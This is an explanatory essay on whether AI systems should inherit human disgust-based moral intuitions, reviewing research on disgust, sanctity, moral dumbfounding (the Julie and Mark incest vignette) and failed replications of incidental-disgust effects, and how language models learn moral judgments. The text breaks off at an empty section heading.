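# Should aligned AI systems inherit human disgust-based moral intuitions?

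## Disgust, sanctity and the choice facing AI developers

Disgust is the emotion of revulsion that makes people want to keep away from something they treat as contaminating. Rotten food, faeces and corpses set it off in many cultures. So does some conduct, and people who find an act disgusting often call it immoral as well, even when they can name nobody whom it hurts. Psychologists group such judgments under sanctity, the moral concern with keeping body and soul clean and undegraded. (Many of them write "purity" for the same concern, and a purity violation is an act that people condemn as degrading or unclean, often with no evident victim.)

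A disgust-based moral intuition is an immediate judgment that something is wrong, based on disgust rather than on any reason the person can give. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what these intuitions are worth. Some think revulsion can alert people to a real wrong before they can explain it, while others think it mostly makes prejudice seem morally justified. This disagreement is now a practical problem for companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots. The models learn moral judgments, including disgust-based ones, from text that people wrote, and people then ask them for advice about sex, food, family and the dead. Developers have to decide how a model should treat these intuitions, or accept whatever it learns from its training data.

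### Where disgust comes from

The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues trace disgust to eating. Humans are omnivores, so they have to learn what counts as food, and anything unfamiliar might nourish or poison them. Haidt, Rozin and colleagues (1997), in *Body, Psyche, and Culture*, distinguish disgust from dislike of a taste. If a vegetable you dislike touches a potato, you still eat the potato. If a cockroach touches it, you probably don't, because people feel disgust at what a thing is and where it has been, not at how it tastes.

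That pattern would make sense as a defence against disease. Most of the objects that disgust Americans are animals, parts of animals, animal waste, or things that resemble these, and microbes and parasites travel mainly by contact with animals and people. Plants can poison people who eat them but seldom infect anyone, and they seldom disgust people. Haidt and colleagues are still cautious about this evolutionary explanation. Small children put almost anything in their mouths, including faeces, and the full response appears only at around five to seven years old. The researchers also know of no other species that treats a clean thing as spoiled because something foul touched it. Each culture teaches its children the parts of the response that evolution did not supply.

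Disgust also extends well beyond food. Americans questioned by the researchers mentioned incest and other sexual acts, wounds and surgery, poor hygiene, and contact with the dead. Haidt and colleagues propose that these things remind people that they are animals and will die as animals do. They note that tears are the only bodily fluid Americans do not find disgusting, and also the only one people regard as uniquely human. A simpler explanation for much of the list is that disgust protects people from infection, which sex, open wounds and corpses can all transmit. Haidt and colleagues object that if health worries drove disgust, people would find skydiving, cyanide and butter disgusting. But those things endanger people without infecting them, so the objection counts against a general fear of harm and leaves the infection explanation mostly intact.

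Two rules govern how disgust spreads. Under the rule of contagion, what has touched something foul stays foul. Many Americans are reluctant to wear clothes that a healthy stranger has worn, and washing the clothes reduces the reluctance only slightly. They are more reluctant if the stranger committed a murder. Under the rule of similarity, people treat what resembles something foul as foul. Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986), in *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, showed that people reject good fudge in the shape of dog faeces, and they found signs of both rules in all 50 people they studied. The people who refuse the fudge know that it is fudge, but knowing that there is no danger does not stop the reaction. This matters when the reaction is to a person or a way of life.

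Disgust at a murderer's clothes is already partly social, and in ordinary speech disgust extends further. Americans call racists and hypocrites disgusting. Haidt and colleagues found that most of the languages they looked at, including French, Russian, Hebrew and Japanese, have a word that covers both bodily and social revulsion. They also asked 24 students in Chicago to describe three events that disgusted them, and 20 students in Hiroshima to do the same for *ken'o*, the nearest Japanese word. Students in both cities mentioned cockroaches and excrement, but most of the answers were social events (70 per cent in Chicago and 61 per cent in Hiroshima). The Chicago students mostly described cruelty and racism, while those in Hiroshima described harsh criticism, quarrels and their own failures, such as not passing an entrance exam. The samples are small, but they make it hard to speak of a single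 human disgust response to conduct. The researchers think disgust spread to social life because every society needs to get people to reject certain things, and an old system for rejecting food was available.

### Sanctity in moral foundations theory

Moral psychologists long treated rules about food, sex and the body as mere convention. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022) recounts how the anthropologist Richard Shweder changed that with interviews in India and the United States. People in both countries condemned unjustified violence, but only the Brahmin Indians condemned a son who eats chicken shortly after his father's death, and they spoke of polluting the soul and defiling the body.

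Haidt, with Jesse Graham and others, later developed moral foundations theory, according to which moral judgment rests on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. (Newer versions divide fairness in two.) They propose that each concern evolved in response to a different problem, which for sanctity was poison and infection, and that cultures then extended sanctity to cover the soul, God's will and the natural order. The theory describes how people judge and doesn't imply that they judge well.

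Researchers often measure the foundations with vignettes, short descriptions of an act that people rate for wrongness. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* gives examples from a standard set. In the care example, a woman comments out loud on how fat another woman looks in her jeans. In the sanctity example, a morgue employee eats his pepperoni pizza off a dead body. Unlike the woman, the corpse can't be hurt, so the theory needs a concern separate from care to explain why people condemn the employee.

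Gray and colleagues doubt that it does. They reviewed the published research and counted about nine different understandings of purity, from respecting God to not eating gross things. They argue that the examples share only the lack of an obvious victim, and that people condemn purity violations because they do see some harm in them. A respondent who rates the morgue vignette may well be thinking of the dead man's family. If this is generally true, many "sanctity" judgments are about harm that the psychologist has failed to notice, and an adviser who dismissed them as squeamishness would miss what people meant.

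### Accompanying, causing and justifying

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims: that disgust accompanies moral judgment, that disgust causes it, and that disgust justifies it.

People often say that a wrong disgusts them, but this doesn't show that disgust accompanies moral judgment, because they may mean that it angers them. Piazza, Landy and colleagues (2017), in *What Disgust Does and Does Not Do for Moral Cognition*, review studies in which English speakers used "disgust" for cheating and unfairness much as they used "anger", while "grossed out" brought to mind blood, vomit and dead bodies. Facial expressions are also ambiguous, because observers often interpret the wrinkled nose, the textbook expression of disgust, as anger. Pizarro, Inbar and Helion (2010), in *On disgust and moral judgment*, note that many of the stories psychologists use to study moral judgment contain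 something physically revolting, so a reader's disgust may be a response to that detail rather than to the wrongness of the act.

Disgust might affect moral judgment modestly, by amplifying it, so that an act people already think wrong seems worse. More ambitiously, it might moralise, making an act seem wrong that nobody had thought wrong before. Pizarro and colleagues find the ambitious version more interesting but less well supported. Some support comes from moral dumbfounding, in which people hold to a verdict while admitting that they cannot give a reason, and fall back on how disgusting the act is. But people also find plenty of things disgusting without thinking them immoral, such as eating pig brains or picking one's nose in private, so disgust alone cannot be enough to make an act seem wrong. Piazza and colleagues go further and judge the evidence for any special causal role to be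 weak and inconsistent. *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025), a review for newcomers, still treats the question as unsettled.

No experiment can establish that disgust justifies a moral judgment, because that depends on whether people have good reason to trust the feeling. According to Scientific American's *Disgust Can Be Morally Valuable*, sceptics think people are too easily disgusted by innocent things and cannot help demonising whoever disgusts them, while advocates assume people can train their disgust towards better targets.

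The claim that disgust helps cause moral judgments matters to both critics and advocates of relying on disgust. A critic may offer a debunking argument, which says that a belief loses support if its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. This argument works against a moral judgment only if disgust is among the judgment's causes. An advocate who thinks that revulsion detects wrongs needs the same premise, because revulsion that merely follows a verdict adds no evidence for it. If those who doubt the causal claim are right, both arguments apply to far fewer judgments.

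### How a language model acquires moral judgments

Language models pick up moral judgments in training, even though they have no body that could feel nausea. In pretraining, a model learns to predict human text, and predicting how a passage about a desecrated grave continues requires some grasp of how people regard such things. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves as an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. The next step is preference optimisation, in which people pick the better of two answers and training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) explains that a second network, the reward model, often learns from those choices to score any answer.

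Models seem to pick up sanctity during pretraining. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 openly available models, half of them before post-training and half after. For each moral foundation, they averaged a model's internal activity as it read relevant vignettes, then subtracted the average for a contrasting set to get a direction inside the model. The directions were distinct and aligned with how people had labelled Reddit posts, and adding one to the model's activity shifted its moral answers predictably. This structure emerged in pretraining, and post-training changed parts of it. Yu and colleagues count the result in favour of moral foundations theory over accounts based on harm alone. It may be weaker evidence than that, because a model trained on text would also separate sanctity from care if people only wrote about the two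 differently, and Gray and colleagues accept that purity is a distinct theme in moral rhetoric.

The stance a model expresses depends heavily on fine-tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same small Llama model on two different datasets. Training on real conversations between people and a chatbot raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, nearing its peak within the first tenth of training. Training on a synthetic set of practice tasks barely changed neutrality but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Standard preference optimisation changed little afterwards, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. The experiments covered topics such as immigration, abortion and climate change, so extending the finding to purity violations is an inference, though a fairly natural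 one. If it holds, a developer who never thinks about disgust still sets the model's attitude to it by choosing sample answers.

### Three meanings of "aligned"

Developers say they want their models to be aligned with human values. For disgust, this could mean matching what people feel, what they would endorse on reflection, or what is right.

A request for advice shows the difference. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) includes a dilemma about a family friend who lives nearby and has very strong body odour because she refuses to shower regularly, believing it is bad for her skin. Suppose someone describes this friend to a chatbot and adds, "My sister says it's degrading and we should stop inviting her. Is our friend doing something wrong?"

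Many people would recoil from the friend and think less of her, and a model that matched their feelings would answer as they would. Its developers would first have to decide whose feelings it should match, as the students in Chicago and Hiroshima suggest. Researchers commonly compare a model's values with opinion polls, and that practice comes closest to this meaning of "aligned".

The sister might change her mind on reflection. She could ask whether she would condemn a friend who washed just as rarely but didn't smell. If she wouldn't, her objection is to the smell and isn't a moral one. But she might instead conclude that people have a duty to care for their bodies, and stand by what she said.

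Whether the friend is doing wrong depends on what people owe themselves and those they share a room with. The sister could be mistaken about that no matter how long she reflects, and so could everyone else. Some philosophers deny that everyone could still be mistaken after ideal reflection, because they think moral truth is whatever people would then endorse. For them the second and third meanings are the same, but a developer still has no survey that measures what people would endorse after such reflection.

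### Reproduce, discount, explain

A developer can choose among three broad policies. A model can *reproduce* the intuition, giving the verdict that disgust leads to. It can *discount* the intuition, giving it little or no weight and answering on other grounds. Or it can *explain* the intuition, reporting it along with its likely sources and the reasons for and against it. Under each policy, a model might answer the question about the friend as follows.

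| Policy | Answer to "Is our friend doing something wrong?" |
|---|---|
| Reproduce | Yes. Letting herself get into that state is degrading, and your sister is right to want some distance. |
| Discount | No. How often she washes is up to her. If the smell is a problem indoors, tell her so kindly and in private, and suggest that she ask a doctor about her skin. |
| Explain | Many people would react as your sister does. The reaction probably owes something to an old defence against infection, and it can easily colour what we think of a person's character. In your sister's favour, guests do have to share the room, and neglecting oneself can be a sign of illness. On the other side, your friend is hurting nobody and may be right about her skin. |

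A model that discounts disgust can still take account of the smell, which bothers people whatever they think of the friend's morals. But the model is not neutral, because "no" is a moral verdict that someone who believes in a duty of bodily cleanliness will dispute. The explaining answer gives no verdict, but it commits the model to a view about what caused the sister's judgment, and psychologists are divided on that question. Its choice of reasons can also sway the reader either way.

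Each of the three policies is compatible with more than one meaning of "aligned". Reproducing disgust is the obvious way to match what people feel, but a developer who aims at what is right would also choose it if convinced that disgust detects real wrongs. For many requests, the choice of policy doesn't change the verdict. For example, a model under any of the three can condemn a butcher who knowingly sells rotten meat, because the customers may fall ill.

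## The siblings who sleep together in secret: can a harmless act be wrong?

Julie and Mark, who are sister and brother, are travelling in France during a break from college. One night, alone in a cabin by the sea, they have sex out of curiosity and for fun. She is on the pill, and he wears a condom. They both enjoy it but agree not to do it again, and they keep it a secret, which brings them closer.

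Haidt and two colleagues wrote this story so that no one is harmed, and most people who read it still say the siblings did wrong. Psychologists have argued for more than twenty years about why. If readers condemn Julie and Mark out of revulsion alone, the story is a clear example of a disgust-based intuition. But perhaps readers condemn them because they don't believe the sex could be harmless.

### The interviews in Virginia

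In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) described what happened when an interviewer argued with 31 University of Virginia undergraduates about the story. Their report came out in a Swedish university's own series without peer review, so later writers often call it unpublished.

The students had five tasks. One was the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. The researchers used it as the comparison because they expected people to reason about it. Two other tasks were the story of the siblings and a story about a woman in a pathology lab who cooks and eats a piece of a body donated for research. In the last two, the interviewer invited students to drink juice into which he had dipped a sterilised cockroach, and to sell him their souls for two dollars by signing a paper marked as not legally binding.

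The interviewer argued against whatever a student said. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) lists the usual objections to the siblings' act: a deformed child, offence to other people, and damage to the relationship. The interviewer replied that the couple had used contraception, that nobody knew, and that they were now closer than before. When students called the act disgusting, he replied that this did not make it wrong.

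The researchers counted it as a sign of moral dumbfounding when students dropped one argument after another, looked confused, or declared that the act was "just wrong". Twenty-three students admitted that they could not explain their views on the siblings, while only two did so over Heinz. Yet few changed their verdict. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that 20 per cent of the students said the act was OK at the start and 32 per cent said so at the end, a difference of about four people in a group of 31. Stanley (2019) notes that researchers have found similar effects with other taboo subjects, including homosexuality and eating a pet dog.

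Haidt concluded that intuition comes before reasons. On his account, a reader feels a flash of revulsion, immediately judges the act wrong, and looks for reasons only when asked. Rationalists hold instead that people reach moral verdicts by applying principles to cases. If they were right, Haidt argued, people who ran out of reasons would give up their verdict, but most of the students did not. In a second study, the team had half the participants do a distracting task at the same time. The distraction made dumbfounding more common but did not change the verdicts, which suggests that people can reach a verdict without reasoning but need reasoning to defend it.

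Haidt concluded more from the interviews than they support. They show that students could not say what had produced their verdicts, but those verdicts could still rest on a principle the students had learned through argument and now applied automatically, without recalling the argument. The interviews also don't show that the feeling was disgust. The questionnaire after each task asked about confusion, irritation, confidence and gut feeling, and a gut feeling need not be disgust. Some students seem not to have been troubled at all. Haidt told Sommers (2005) in an interview that some people were "comfortably dumbfounded", saying calmly that they couldn't explain it and that it was just wrong.

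### Did people believe the story?

Royzman and colleagues suspected that readers of the vignette had a good reason to object, which was that they didn't believe it. They asked 24 students to rate how believable its claims were, from 0 to 100. The students believed that Julie and Mark would keep their secret (83 on average), but doubted that the pair would never do it again (37), that their relationship would not suffer (25), and that nobody would be worse off (20).

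Haidt could answer that the interviewer's arguments would have cleared up these doubts. So the researchers repeated the interviews with another 28 students, 21 of whom condemned the act. The interviewer read 19 of these 21 a statement that the siblings had taken every precaution and that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the 19 changed their verdict, but most withdrew their reasons. A total of 15 students endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt the act was wrong. By Haidt's standards, many of the students were dumbfounded.

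Then the interviewer asked whether the students could actually believe that the act would have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them. All 21 said no. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all 17 agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressed to, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible. The interview had changed what the students were willing to say but had hardly changed their beliefs. This should worry anyone who tests moral views by argument, because people who stop giving reasons may still have them.

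In a third study, the researchers surveyed 53 students three times over six weeks to find people who really had no reason to object. To qualify, a student had to accept that the siblings would come to no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if somebody gets hurt. Fourteen students qualified, and only four of them had condemned the act. In follow-up interviews, one of the four withdrew her verdict, another gave up the principle about harm, and a third explained that by "not OK" he had meant only that society disapproves. The fourth stuck to his verdict and could not reconcile it with his other answers. Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53, which did not differ significantly from zero.

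That figure is too low, because 39 of the 53 could not have counted as dumbfounded whatever they did. A fairer figure is one in 14, or four in 14 before the interviews. It is also odd to test whether one case differs from none, since a single real case shows that dumbfounding happens. The study does show that most of the people who condemned Julie and Mark had some belief that could support the verdict.

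### How common is dumbfounding?

*Reasons or rationalizations*, by McHugh, McGann and colleagues, replies that people can hold a belief that would support their verdict without having reached the verdict because of it. People readily tick a reason that a researcher offers them, so the team set stricter tests. In one study, participants explained their verdict in their own words straight after reading the story, and the researchers excluded only those who had both written down a reason and later endorsed it. In another, they also checked whether people applied the same reason about harm consistently in other situations. Few did, and under these rules dumbfounding reappeared. The team also objected that Royzman's last round of interviews put social pressure on four people to look consistent, by telling them that their answers conflicted and inviting them to revise. Royzman and colleagues had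 blamed social pressure for the original result.

The same team had already repeated the Virginia interviews and then moved the procedure to a computer. Their *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017) reports that people admitted to having no reason in 17 per cent of cases in the interviews and 16 to 20 per cent on the computer. These rates are far below the 68 per cent a reader might take from the Virginia study by counting everybody who kept condemning the act.

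All of these participants came from Western countries. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the computer task to students in China and a sample of Indians, most of them in their early twenties. Each participant judged a story, read three counterarguments, and then chose one of three answers: there was nothing wrong with the act, it was wrong and they could give a reason, or it was wrong but they could think of no reason. Only the last answer counted as dumbfounding. The stories included the Heinz dilemma and the trolley problem, in which somebody pushes a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people.

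| Share choosing "wrong, but I can't think of a reason" | Siblings | Eating a cadaver | Trolley | Heinz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (42 people) | 16.7% | 31.0% | 21.4% | 19.0% |
| India (181 people) | 18.2% | 24.3% | 26.0% | 11.0% |

The researchers did not show the incest story to a third sample, mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, because they feared it would offend. They used milder stories instead, and 16 per cent of participants were dumbfounded when judging one in which a family eats its dog after a car kills it.

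About one person in six, then, condemns the siblings and admits to having no reason. But in both samples, more people lacked a reason for their judgment about the trolley problem than for their judgment about the siblings, and nobody thinks disgust explains why people object to pushing a man off a bridge. In the Virginia interviews, dumbfounding had seemed peculiar to taboo acts. In these larger samples, people sometimes lacked reasons for other kinds of moral judgment too, so being dumbfounded is poor evidence that someone's judgment comes from disgust.

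McHugh and colleagues think that people learn to sort acts into right and wrong much as they learn other categories, through repeated examples. People rarely discuss a taboo act, so they learn that it is considered wrong without hearing the arguments. The paper mentions a 2016 petition to the Scottish parliament to legalise incest between consenting adults. A committee rejected it in under a minute without debate, and the chair reportedly called the idea "abhorrent".

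### Risk when nothing goes wrong

The philosophers Daniel Jacobson and Peter Railton defend the intuition differently, arguing that an act can be wrong because of the harm it risked, even if none occurred. Most people condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, and the fact that nobody was hurt gives them no reason to stop condemning him. Jacobson calls what Julie and Mark did "reckless and licentious", as McHugh and colleagues quote him. The siblings could not have known that the night would bring them closer. On this view, people are responding to the danger of acts of this type, so the happy ending that Haidt's team supplied is irrelevant.

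Some of the answers in Royzman's second study fit this well. Of the 21 students who condemned the act, 12 chose from a list of reasons that it *could* have harmed the siblings emotionally, and ten chose that it *would* have. Eight chose that it could have harmed people close to the siblings. The interviewer's assurance that no harm would occur doesn't address an objection to the risk the siblings took.

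Other evidence fits less well. If people were judging the risk, they should be more lenient when the risk is smaller. For their second study, Royzman and colleagues added a line to the story saying that the siblings had no regrets, and 75 per cent of the students condemned the act. In the third study, which used the original version, 68 per cent did. The groups were small and separate, so this is only a hint. A proper test would give the same people versions with different odds of harm. Someone who really objected to the risk would also object to similar risks elsewhere, but few participants in McHugh's experiments applied their reasons about harm consistently.

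Explaining the verdict also does not justify it. Julie and Mark mostly endanger themselves, and both agreed to the risk, unlike the strangers the drunk driver endangers. Brothers and sisters also take serious risks with their relationship when they start a business together or lend each other large sums, and other people may call that foolish but hardly immoral. The risk to Julie and Mark's parents, if the secret came out, is a better objection, but it seems too small to account for how strongly people feel about incest.

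### Three accounts of purity judgments

Haidt and Graham hold that sanctity is a moral concern separate from harm, with a special link to disgust. If they are right, we should expect people to condemn a purity violation even when they see no harm in it, and to condemn it more strongly the more it disgusts them, however harmful they think it is.

Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and others trace the condemnation to perceived harm instead. Even the Brahmins who objected to the son's eating chicken believed that the meal harmed someone, by keeping his dead father's soul from reaching the afterlife. This account predicts that condemnation will rise and fall with perceived harm, and that cultures will differ over purity because they disagree about what is harmful. In their 2022 review, Gray and colleagues found no good evidence for a separate mental mechanism behind purity judgments, and noted that researchers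 have classed incest as a purity violation along with untidy rooms and unmatched clothes.

Léo Fitouchi, Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard also reject the link to disgust, but they explain the condemnation by self-control, whereas Gray explains it by harm. According to Tybur and Lieberman's summary in *There are no beautiful surfaces without a terrible depth* (2023), they argue that people condemn some bodily pleasures because they take indulgence as a sign of weak self-control and expect such people to be unreliable partners in cooperation. If this is right, people should object most to what the act suggests about the person, and object less if the person shows restraint.

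Several comparisons of disgust with perceived harm support Gray's side. In Royzman's third study, students who doubted that the siblings' relationship would survive unharmed were much more likely to condemn the act. So were those who reported more nausea and loss of appetite at the story, but when the researchers considered both together, only doubt about the relationship still predicted the verdict. They measured nausea two weeks after the doubt and six weeks after the verdict, which may have weakened its link to the verdict. Piazza and colleagues describe similar results for spitting at the dinner table, and for dilemmas in which a character can prevent a serious harm by committing incest. They also discuss an older study in which feelings predicted condemnation of sexual acts better than beliefs about harm did. However, its participants were asked only how a photograph of the act would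 make them feel, so their answers could have reflected embarrassment or anger as easily as disgust.

Brain imaging supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Oaten, Stevenson and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger*, scanned 22 people as they read pairs of sentences with similar revolting content. In one pair, a cockroach runs across somebody's plate in the first sentence, and somebody drops it there on purpose in the second. After the researchers subtracted the brain response to the first kind of sentence from the response to the second, the remainder looked more like anger than disgust. But most of the immoral acts in the study have obvious victims, such as the owner of the plate, so it provides little evidence about acts like Julie and Mark's.

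None of this proves that perceived harm causes the condemnation. Gray's own experiments show that people who think an act is wrong are quick to assume it hurts somebody, and Royzman and colleagues concede that some of their students may have inferred the harm from the wrongness. If people usually judge the act wrong first and infer the harm afterward, the correlations would look the same, but perceived harm wouldn't explain the condemnation.

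Pluralists can also point to people who condemn an act and cite reasons other than harm. Royzman and colleagues gave 26 students at the University of Pennsylvania a story about a woman who cuts up an old national flag to clean her bathroom. About a quarter thought it wrong, citing respect for the nation and its history. In Haidt's earlier research, poorer respondents, especially in Brazil, condemned the flag-cutter far more often than well-off Philadelphians did. Whether the harm account can explain these judgments depends on how broadly "harm" is defined. If it includes insulting a nation, the account covers nearly everything and stops making predictions that could fail.

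The anthropologists Astuti and Bloch offer a reading of incest that lies between the two camps. They did long fieldwork in Madagascar, where people say that incest makes crops fail and children die, even if the couple did not know they were related. Like the students in Virginia, their informants could not give a satisfactory answer when asked why. Astuti and Bloch suggest that both groups had moved from thinking about two individuals to wondering what a society would be like if brothers and sisters could sleep together. The Virginia interviews do not test this directly. But in Royzman's third study, about seven in ten of those who thought it inherently wrong to break a moral norm explained this by the bad consequences for people in general. Such an objection concerns the rule, so the interviewer's points about one couple's contraception do not answer it.

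The evidence for the self-control account is mostly indirect. In earlier studies by Royzman's team, some students called the siblings impulsive and irresponsible. Uhlmann and Zhu asked people about a harmless but offensive act and found that they were less often dumbfounded when justifying their view of the person's character than when justifying their view of the act, as one would expect if they were really judging character. Tybur and Lieberman are unconvinced. They note that many societies have condemned sex between men, even though a man who prefers men leaves more women for his rivals, which they consider highly cooperative. Their objection misses part of the account, because people may see a lapse of self-control in an act that does them no harm. The siblings pose a harder problem. They show some restraint by stopping after one night, and two strangers who did the same on holiday would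 show no more self-control, yet most readers would judge the strangers far less harshly. The account may explain judgments of drunkenness or gluttony better than judgments of incest.

### People who grow up together

In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edvard Westermarck proposed that people who spend their childhood together come to find the idea of sex with each other repellent. Biologists consider this aversion useful because the children of close relatives have a higher risk of inherited disease. But people can't perceive a genetic relationship directly, so the mind has to rely on signs of it.

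Debra Lieberman and her colleagues identified two such signs for siblings. One is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, which is good evidence that the baby is a brother or sister. Younger siblings never see this happen with an older one, so they depend on the second sign, how long the two children lived together under the same parents' care. Tybur and Lieberman report that both signs predict how averse people are to sex with their own sibling. If the explanation is right, siblings raised apart may feel no aversion, while unrelated children raised together may feel it strongly. It might also help explain why the vignette is so hard to believe, since Julie and Mark presumably grew up together and seem to feel no aversion.

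The same two signs also predict how strongly people condemn incest between *other* siblings. Perhaps the disgust people feel at the thought of doing it themselves also leads them to condemn those who do. Tybur and Lieberman add that people lose little by supporting a rule against something they would never want to do.

This is better evidence that disgust plays a role than anything in the Virginia interviews, but it doesn't show that moral foundations theory is right, and Tybur and Lieberman also doubt that theory. The aversion is specific to sex with kin, and its causes have nothing to do with spoiled food. That may explain why Royzman and colleagues, in an earlier study, found no significant link between general disgust sensitivity and condemnation of Julie and Mark. A questionnaire about disgust in general could easily miss a feeling that depends on whom someone lived with as a child.

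It also gives critics of such intuitions a debunking argument. Suppose one reader grew up with a brother and another was an only child, and the first condemns Julie and Mark more severely. Both read the same story, so the extra severity seems to reflect the first reader's upbringing rather than the act. A defender might reply that the first reader knows better how valuable a sibling bond is and what Julie and Mark stood to lose. That is possible, but it makes the verdict a judgment about harm, and the reader should then soften it if told that Julie and Mark grew up apart and have no such bond to lose.

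### What a model would inherit

If Haidt and Graham are right, a language model that absorbs the common verdict on Julie and Mark learns to treat sanctity as a value separate from avoiding harm. Evidence about how the siblings fared afterwards would not count against that value, because it does not depend on harm. A developer would have to decide whether sanctity deserves weight in its own right, and for whom.

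If Gray and Schein are right, the verdict the model learns is a guess about harm. The model would have learned it from what people write about incest in general, much of which probably concerns children, coercion or broken families, so the guess could be badly wrong for two consenting adults who use contraception. A model that repeated the verdict without considering those facts would be making a mistake by the standards of the people it learned from. But discounting the verdict is also risky, because the guess may be right even when nobody can defend it. The students in Royzman's interviews dropped reasons they still believed, only because the interviewer kept telling them that no harm was done. A chatbot that answers every worry about a family secret with "but who is hurt?" could do the same to its users and mistake their silence for agreement.

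If Fitouchi, André and Baumard are right, the model learns a rule about discipline, that people who give in to one appetite will let other people down when it counts. Developers could check this rule against evidence on how people behave. The rule would also affect the model's responses on topics other than sex. For example, the model might treat a user who mentions a drunken weekend as less trustworthy on an unrelated question about money or work.

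## Bad smells and dirty desks: does disgust change moral judgment?

The story of Julie and Mark can't show whether disgust causes condemnation, because readers are judging the same act that disgusts them. Psychologists try to separate the two by using incidental disgust, which comes from something unrelated to the act. They might randomly assign people to a foul-smelling room or a clean one and ask both groups to judge the same acts. If the people in the foul-smelling room judge more harshly, the smell is the most likely reason.

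Early experiments found that disgust changed people's moral judgments, and philosophers used this result in arguments about whether moral intuitions deserve any trust. Larger experiments later failed to find the effect. Computer scientists have since run similar tests on language models, using unpleasant text instead of smells, and some models' moral answers change a good deal.

### Hypnosis, fart spray and bitter drinks

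In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, which was "often" for half of them and "take" for the rest. Everyone then rated the same six stories about wrongdoing. On average, people rated an act as worse when the story contained their word. The philosopher Joshua May reviews the results in *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?* (2014).

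A second experiment added a story in which nobody does anything wrong. Dan, a student council representative, picks discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. Some people who had read their trigger word wrote that Dan seemed to be "up to something". Several philosophers took this as evidence that disgust alone can make an innocent act seem wrong.

The ratings don't support that. On a scale from 0 (not at all wrong) to 100 (extremely wrong), Dan's average was 2.7 without the trigger word and 14 with it. May points out that 14 still counts as "not wrong", and that an early draft of the paper mentioned only two people out of 63 who gave Dan a high rating. The effect was significant for only two of the six stories in the first experiment, about sex between cousins and a bribe, and for one of seven in the second. All the participants were also unusually easy to hypnotise.

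Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues tested the effect of disgust without hypnosis in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008). In their first experiment, people judged four acts in clean air or near commercial fart spray. On a seven-point scale where lower numbers mean stronger condemnation, the average was 3.75 in clean air, 3.15 with a mild stink and 3.18 with a strong one. In the other three experiments, people sat at a sticky desk littered with old food, recalled a disgusting experience, or watched a film scene about a filthy toilet. In these, disgust made judgments harsher only among people who said they were quick to notice changes in their own bodies, such as a dry mouth.

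In 2011, Kendall Eskine and two colleagues tested the effect of taste. They gave 57 students a bitter drink, a sweet one or water, then showed them stories from the hypnosis study. The students who had the bitter drink judged the acts more harshly.

May accepted these results but argued that they show less than people thought. Disgust made some judgments a little more severe but did not change them from "fine" to "wrong". He cited an experiment on typefaces, which suggests that disgust may affect moral judgment about as much as a hard-to-read font does. People who had read three stories in a hard-to-read font rated the next one 7.5 out of 10 for wrongness if it was easy to read. People who went from easy fonts to a hard one rated the same story 8.7.

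May also thinks that small changes in severity pose little threat to our moral beliefs, since people mostly want to know whether an act is wrong rather than how wrong. This seems to understate the problem, because somebody deciding whether to forgive a friend or how long to imprison a burglar needs to know how wrong the act was. But this matters only if disgust really does change how severely people judge.

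### The effect shrinks

In *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?* (2015), Landy and Goodwin combined every study they could find, published or not, in which researchers had induced incidental disgust before or during a moral judgment task. Across 50 studies, the disgusted group judged more harshly by an average of about a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.11). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen undisgusted person about 53 times in 100. The effect was largest when tastes or smells induced the disgust.

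Even this figure is probably too high. Journals prefer positive results, so studies that find nothing often go unpublished, and an average of the rest exaggerates the effect. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the estimate fell to −0.01. They add that many of the experiments had confounds, so 0.11 is best read as an upper limit. The correction is uncertain too, because it infers the missing studies from the pattern of the available ones. It shows that the published record can't establish an effect, but it doesn't rule one out.

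Schnall and her co-authors replied that the meta-analysis had confirmed most of their findings but that its conclusion was wrong. They had never said that disgust affects everybody equally. In three of their four experiments, the effect had depended on how closely people attend to their bodies, and an average over everyone would hide that.

Johnson and colleagues tested this defence directly in two studies with 1,412 people in total, reported in *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*. Disgust did not make judgments more severe overall, or among people who were sensitive to their bodily states. In 2020 Ghelfi and colleagues reported a repeat of the bitter-drink experiment at several universities, with 11 samples and more than 1,100 people, about twenty times the original number. They found no reliable effect. This result is stronger evidence than the meta-analysis, because the laboratories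 pooled all their data regardless of the results, and because taste was one of the methods that had seemed to work best.

Neither project can exclude a very small effect. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 2,600 people to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.11. But an effect that small would hardly matter to anyone's moral life, and it is much smaller than the original experiments seemed to show. Schnall's laboratory still takes a different view. Its University of Cambridge page, *Emotions and Morality*, describes the 2008 finding as replicated and extended by other researchers.

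### Is it disgust or just discomfort?

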